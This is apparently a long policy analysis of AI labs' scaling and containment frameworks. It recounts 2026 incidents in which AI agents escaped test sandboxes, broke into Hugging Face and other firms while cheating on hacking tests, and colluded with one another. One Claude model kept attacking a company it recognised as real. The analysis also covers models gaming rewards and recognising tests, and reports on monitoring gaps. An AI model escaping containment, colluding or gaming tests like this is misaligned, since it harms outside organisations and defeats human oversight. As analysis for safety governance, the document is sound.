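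In practice, containment mostly meant protecting the weights from theft. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic wrote that its containment measures for this level "primarily concern security". It thought such a model would be unlikely to get past even simple protections around its own weights, so it considered theft the greater danger. The measures were meant to make criminals unlikely to succeed and to ensure that a foreign state could do so only at significant expense.

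This sense of the word is narrower than either of Suleyman's, but the policy came closer to a working rule than anything he has proposed. Anthropic promised to test its models whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because that margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model that passed one test should not reach the dangerous level before the next.

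Anthropic also committed to pausing training and investigating if a model set off a warning before the containment measures were ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would immediately lock access to the weights, and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

By October 2024 the policy had dropped the term and used "Security Standard" and "Deployment Standard" instead, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic admitted that in the policy's first year it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that its methods could not confidently measure the sixfold margin. It extended the interval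 between tests to six months.

Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

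The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", or until it no longer has a significant lead.
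- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In 2023 Anthropic wanted to contain a model. It now uses the word again, but applies it to a level of risk, which includes misuse by customers and sabotage by the model as well as theft.

The two situations leave out the one that worries people most, in which a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Anthropic would then have no obligation to wait. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it won't promise to. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

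Anthropic had rejected a similar argument in a footnote to the original policy. It wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for its own to do so, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The criticism is fair, because a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard. Anthropic's policy now includes a version of Suleyman's 2023 defence of Inflection, that others would build the models anyway.

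In Anthropic's favour, its current policy openly admits what its competitors might simply do when the time came. The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to argue quietly that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If a report relies heavily on that argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. For other reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board and the trust.

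### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it passes the threshold for automated research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The policy gives an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make training three times as efficient, progress amounts to

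3 × 3 = 9 times per year

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times per year

It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and that progress will speed up further if the trend continues. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an investor document in which Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because the earlier one is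 about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

The 2023 policy required training to stop if a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready. The current policy instead calls for more research on security, fuller records of internal development, and reports that outsiders review. It requires a delay only in the two situations involving competitors.

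Anthropic did slow down that month, but voluntarily. It paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and delayed training its next model, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also adopted an internal rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

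### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's main rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 the company published a separate document on its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model with high capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the high level. It also requires them during development at the critical level, according to a passage quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. OpenAI has tied protections during development to a named level of capability, which Microsoft's general promise to pause does not do.

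OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company acted because it could not show that Astra was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Suleyman wants. It also resembles the cautious answer to the halting problem, in which a developer treats "undecided" like "harmful".

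The requirement itself is looser. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders judge whether they do, with advice from an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on GreaterWrong, objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It does welcome the attention OpenAI now gives to misaligned models in internal use.

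OpenAI's rules also account for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the situation has really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Microsoft still has a ceiling of medium risk, though the two companies define their levels differently.

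### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind asks its developers for a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows broad deployment of a model only after an internal governance body has reviewed and approved its safety case.

Of the four companies' methods, the safety case is closest in form to the release condition. A developer writing one has to explain why its tests would have found the danger if it existed, whereas a developer that only runs tests may conclude that a model is safe because they found nothing, even if the tests were poor. For the hacking model, the developer might argue that the isolated computers have no physical connection to any network, and that skilled attackers using the best available models have failed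 to reach one. A reviewer could then challenge each step of the argument.

In September 2025, DeepMind extended this method to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for machine learning research, in a passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes. DeepMind said such deployments can also pose risk. For example, a model that writes code for its successor could do lasting damage even if no customer ever used it.

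In April 2026 DeepMind added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to start assessing and reducing some risks earlier. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the update also raised the security standard for models that people might misuse, with better protection against insiders and well-funded groups. ConductAtlas notes that DeepMind admits in the framework that some monitoring tools are still under development, and that the security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

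### The four sets of rules compared

| | What the company must show | Rules for internal use | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (February 2026) | Each risk with a threshold is low or medium after mitigation | Testing starts during training, but the formal approval concerns deployment | Executive officers or their delegates | Microsoft pauses development and deployment |
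| Anthropic (July 2026) | The benefits justify the risks, with reasons in a published report | Reports also cover the riskiest internal models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | At the critical level, safeguards must be in place during development | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The model has to wait for safeguards, but OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a similar model |
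| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | A documented safety case | The method covers large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds | An internal governance body | The model does not go into broad deployment |

Microsoft makes the broadest promise to stop, but has no threshold for the risk that Suleyman talks about most. Anthropic describes that risk in more detail but promises less. When staff rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive systems, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

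Anthropic's treatment of internal use is also more developed than the table shows. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review process before internal deployment. When Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, the policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime.

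All four companies keep the final decision to themselves, and each can change its own rules. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years. Many of the changes were sensible, and a company should be able to revise its policy when it learns something about testing. But a threshold that the developer can move is weaker than one that a regulator sets, particularly when a valuable model is about to cross it. Publishing the changes helps a little. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas Microsoft allows itself up to 30 days after adopting a material change, so it could release a model under rules that outsiders had not yet seen.

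### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could have scored 52 per cent by combining the best practices already in the twelve frameworks.

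They found that nearly every framework lacked two things that matter for a release condition: a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a statement of which capabilities would lead the company to pause development. The grades predate Microsoft's 2026 revision and Anthropic's rewrite. Microsoft has since added loss of control but set no threshold for it, so the change would probably earn little credit on either point. Anthropic has moved further away from fixed lists of required protections, arguing that they are too rigid for models nobody has built yet.

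A framework's grade measures the quality of the document, not whether the company follows it. In October 2026, METR reviewed the evidence for Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

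## Have the limits held, and has any system been held back?

In July 2026, AI agents got out of an isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their capabilities and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also entered other organisations' systems during capability tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

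Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had spread through part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

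OpenAI's staff found the agents on 19 July, after a security alert about the company's own network. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It later added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

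The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, although they should have been working separately. Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answer, which did not improve their scores. A system can therefore defeat its limits while pursuing an ordinary goal that people gave it. Suleyman's ban on systems that set their own goals would have been hard to apply here, because some agents drifted from their assigned task to collecting access and credentials for the group, and nobody could say exactly when the goal had become their own.

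Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity at the time. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the agents were communicating, or understand what it meant. Staff finished repairing the affected service on 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access. It could have stopped them at any time, as Nadella's emergency brake requires, but the people in charge did not know they had a reason to.

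OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment beforehand and judged it sound, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. This mistake matters more for the release condition than the missed warnings do, because a company might make the same mistake when it certifies that a system is containable.

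Hugging Face ran into the limits on other companies' models when it sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. *The Coming Wave* called for a ban on the open release of powerful models, but in this case an open model helped with the cleanup after a closed model had escaped. The episode shows a drawback of the ban that the book does not discuss, though it doesn't show that open release is safe, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

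### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

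| Model | Who was affected | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that lost credentials and had several hundred rows of live data exposed | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen computers that ran its malicious software, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then used | It considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation |
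| An internal research model | A company whose internet-facing application it broke into | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The search also missed a set of tests, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, a January 2026 break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Staff scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

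The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a similar failure on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure was in how the model used it.

Such behaviour can be rare and still do damage. In Anthropic's figures, the first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a thousand runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including even one break-in. The actual risk depended on how each test was set up. Even so, developers run these tests many thousands of times, and a containment test of a thousand attempts could easily miss a behaviour that later turns up in ordinary work.

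In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That was partly fair, since Claude had no barrier to break through and had false information about where it was. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed its security operations and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also retreated from a letter to Congress that had attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

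These cases bear on Suleyman's argument that containment must come before alignment. Anthropic relied on a limit that did not exist, so only Claude's own judgement protected the companies it found. In the first review's three incidents, one of the three models stopped. It was the newest, though Anthropic warns against reading a trend into so few cases. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data, but the others carried on. When a company runs thousands of agents, good behaviour by most of them is not enough to prevent harm.

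### Why a release condition did not cover these failures

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so it could have complied fully with Suleyman's release condition and the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. His pledge to halt development of runaway systems would have applied only if somebody had recognised the danger while the model was still in the laboratory.

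Testing may even be riskier than release, because developers test models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out the most the models can do. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A strict release condition would lead to more tests like these, because they provide the evidence it requires.

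Outside testers don't remove the problem. Anthropic's four incidents happened in environments built by another firm, and the fifth case happened at a government institute, the kind of body that might one day judge whether a system is containable. Laboratories that work with dangerous germs have to meet containment rules before the germs arrive. A similar rule for AI would have to take effect before a system is first tested with tools, and apply to everyone who runs such tests.

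### What the companies changed

OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. It moved riskier work into more strongly isolated environments, restricted internet access and tightened control of model weights. It also extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for this monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

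One of OpenAI's new rules is unusually concrete. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. However, the rule is internal, and outsiders can't see how often staff follow it.

Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside firms until it had new rules for those firms. By default, testers should now cut off internet access, check the isolation before every test and first have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around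 it.

Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the months before the incidents, and admits that this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. It also suspects that flaws in training contributed. To check, it trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not go nearly as far. The experiment suggests that what a model is rewarded for in training partly determines how far it will go to get past its limits.

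The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate these incidents, in which models got out by accident. Anthropic has also deliberately kept a model from the public.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The case closely resembles the example of the imaginary hacking model given at the beginning.

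In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for the leap. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The review supports Anthropic's caution, since attackers need to exploit flaws. It gives weaker support to the hope that the selected organisations would find many more flaws than with older tools.

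On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic said that Fable 5's abilities exceeded those of any model it had made generally available, according to *All the news about Anthropic's new AI fight with the White House*. It justified the release by pointing to safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model, rather than by arguing that Fable 5 was less capable. Anthropic also gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

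Anthropic therefore justified its April decision by what the model could do, and its June decision by what the safeguards would stop customers from doing with it. This follows the company frameworks, which allow a developer to sell a dangerous model once it has added enough protection. Within three days, it was disputed whether the protection was enough.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly warned officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers said they had found ways to make the model provide information that could help with cyberattacks. Concerns about unauthorised Chinese access were another reported reason, according to Nolan (2026)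 in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*.

Officials first spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a commercial model. Customers had Fable 5 again by the end of August.

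Washington showed that someone outside a company can get a frontier model off the market in an afternoon. It imposed a consequence but published no test, so other developers could not learn from the order what their own models would have to pass.

The Mythos restriction is only partly an example of holding a system back. Anthropic gave up sales, and Amodei lists the delay among the company's costly decisions for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions he lists were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The restriction was also mainly meant to prevent misuse. It fits Suleyman's broad sense of containment, which includes denying a technology to people who would do harm with it, but it does not show that Anthropic doubted its ability to confine the model. Anthropic did deploy Mythos Preview on a limited basis, to selected outside organisations.

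### How often Claude models leave a weak sandbox

Anthropic has since published figures on how often its models leave a sandbox that it deliberately weakened. It counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

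The fall from 39 per cent is large, but the difference between the last two figures is too small to mean much without the number of scenarios. All three figures measure a model's inclination to exploit a weakness left in its sandbox on purpose. They are little evidence of how strong a proper sandbox is, or of whether a model could find a flaw in one that nobody had weakened. In Suleyman's terms, this is closer to a test of alignment than of containment.

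A model may also have behaved well because it noticed the test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The improvement since Mythos 5 may therefore come partly from recognising tests better, and the figures can't show how much.

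Even at face value, 3.1 per cent is a high rate for a system that runs as thousands of copies. The scenarios tempt the model on purpose, so the rate in customers' ordinary use should be much lower. A company could still use a rate like this as a condition for release, if it declared the maximum in advance.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic used eight claims to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One was that the models were probably not concealing strong abilities. Others concerned how likely severe misalignment was and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. In the worst case, where a model was badly misaligned in every setting and nobody knew, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

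METR judged in October that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which is little support for the claims about safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

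A safety argument that depends on models' limited abilities becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. METR's judgement covers the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company could use the same terms to suppress a harsher review.

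METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, because the danger is fast progress, it matters that outsiders didn't hear of the crossing until some months later.

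Outside scrutiny of internal use had begun earlier in the year with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment did not prevent the summer's failures, some of which had already happened or were under way.

### Has anyone stopped developing a model?

No company has publicly said that it abandoned a model intended for release because it could not contain the model. OpenAI came closest when it shut down a research model that had escaped, though it gave up no product by doing so. Suleyman pledged roughly this kind of shutdown at Microsoft, but he wanted the halt to come before the escape.

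OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It did so because of the Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over such concerns before. After the delay, OpenAI released models under the Astra name. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

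Anthropic has interrupted training several times, mostly because of problems with what its models were learning. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. After the July incidents it paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks, this time because it needed better monitoring and containment. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

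So developers can stop when they choose to, even partway through training a valuable model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing assures the public that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting the run, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

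## Can AI companies restrain themselves, alone or together?

The companies ordered the 2026 pauses themselves and could also end them. Suleyman had spent years trying to set up a firmer restraint, a company whose structure would make it weigh the public interest against its owners' profits, but neither of his attempts lasted.

### DeepMind and Inflection

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board but never publicly named its members. The founders then asked for a separate legal structure, which Suleyman calls a "global interest company" in *The Coming Wave*, with independent trustees in addition to the usual directors. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders thought no single corporation should control technology as powerful as they hoped to build. By then Google had ended the years-long talks, and Suleyman had moved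 from DeepMind to Google. The founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company and needed Google's money and computers for their research.

Suleyman could choose Inflection's structure himself, and the company was a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That duty doesn't prevent employees from leaving. In March 2024 Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff went to Microsoft, which agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, according to Reuters. Inflection was left without most of the people who could build a frontier model, though its public purpose hadn't changed.

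### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles what DeepMind's founders wanted. The trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, though the rules allow amendments.

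Suppose Anthropic's chief executive approves the imaginary hacking model and the trustees consider it unsafe. The company's release rules give the trustees no veto in most cases, so they would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace them with people who would. That could take weeks, and if the model's weights leaked in the meantime, nobody could recall them. The trust is therefore better suited to removing managers who are repeatedly careless than to stopping a particular release.

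Even removing managers may fail if the staff side with them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. He returned within five days. The episode showed that a board's legal power has little force if the people who build the models can leave for a competitor, though the dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model.

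Microsoft has no equivalent of the trust. Its shareholders elect the directors, and executive officers or their delegates approve releases. Suleyman could presumably refuse to put a model forward, but Nadella could overrule or replace him. If Suleyman were replaced, his pledge to halt any system that might "run away from us" would depend on his successor.

Microsoft also offers customers other companies' models, which its draft code of conduct does not cover. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the glossary limits the code to Microsoft's own MAI models and excludes others that the company merely uses or hosts. For example, the code applies to an MAI model in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, but not to the product around it. Customers therefore need to know which model is answering to tell whether the code applies.

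### Why a careful company might release anyway

A company may release a model even when all its directors would rather wait, because they expect to lose customers to a competitor if they wait. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating.

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model. Each can release its model now or wait six months to make it safer. The market is worth $8 billion. If both release at the same time, they split it equally, but if one releases first, it gets the whole market. Each early release costs each company an expected $3 billion, because an accident with either model would bring lawsuits and lost trust for both. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

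| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A releases now | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If B releases, A loses 2 by releasing and 3 by waiting. So A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and each loses 2, although each would have earned 4 if both had waited.

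A company gains by releasing whenever the extra sales (here 4) are worth more than its own share of the expected damage (here 3). The table leaves out harm to the public, and adding it would not change either company's choice unless the companies had to pay for it.

Now suppose they agree to wait, and each can inspect the other. Let p be the probability that B notices A's preparations in time to release its own model on the same day. If A breaks the agreement, it can expect

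5 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 5 − 7p

A gets 4 by waiting, so it gains from breaking the agreement only if p is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Even mediocre inspections would be enough to deter it. But if going first were worth 20 instead of 8, perhaps because the model could help A build its successor, A could expect 17 − 19p from breaking the agreement, and inspections would have to succeed more than 68 per cent of the time. The companies therefore need the best inspections for the models that speed up AI research.

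Verification works in this example only because B can punish A, which it does by releasing an unsafe model of its own. That is a bad way to enforce a safety agreement. A fine would be better, but the companies would need a contract or a law to impose one.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Felstead contrasts this conditional offer with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on every laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

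### The proposals of September 2026

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories of the statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories accepted that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

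On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and because, after the Hugging Face break-in, he feared that similar agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

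His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
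3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step is supposed to make the second verifiable. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he did not say in the plan's outline what pace he would consider too fast.

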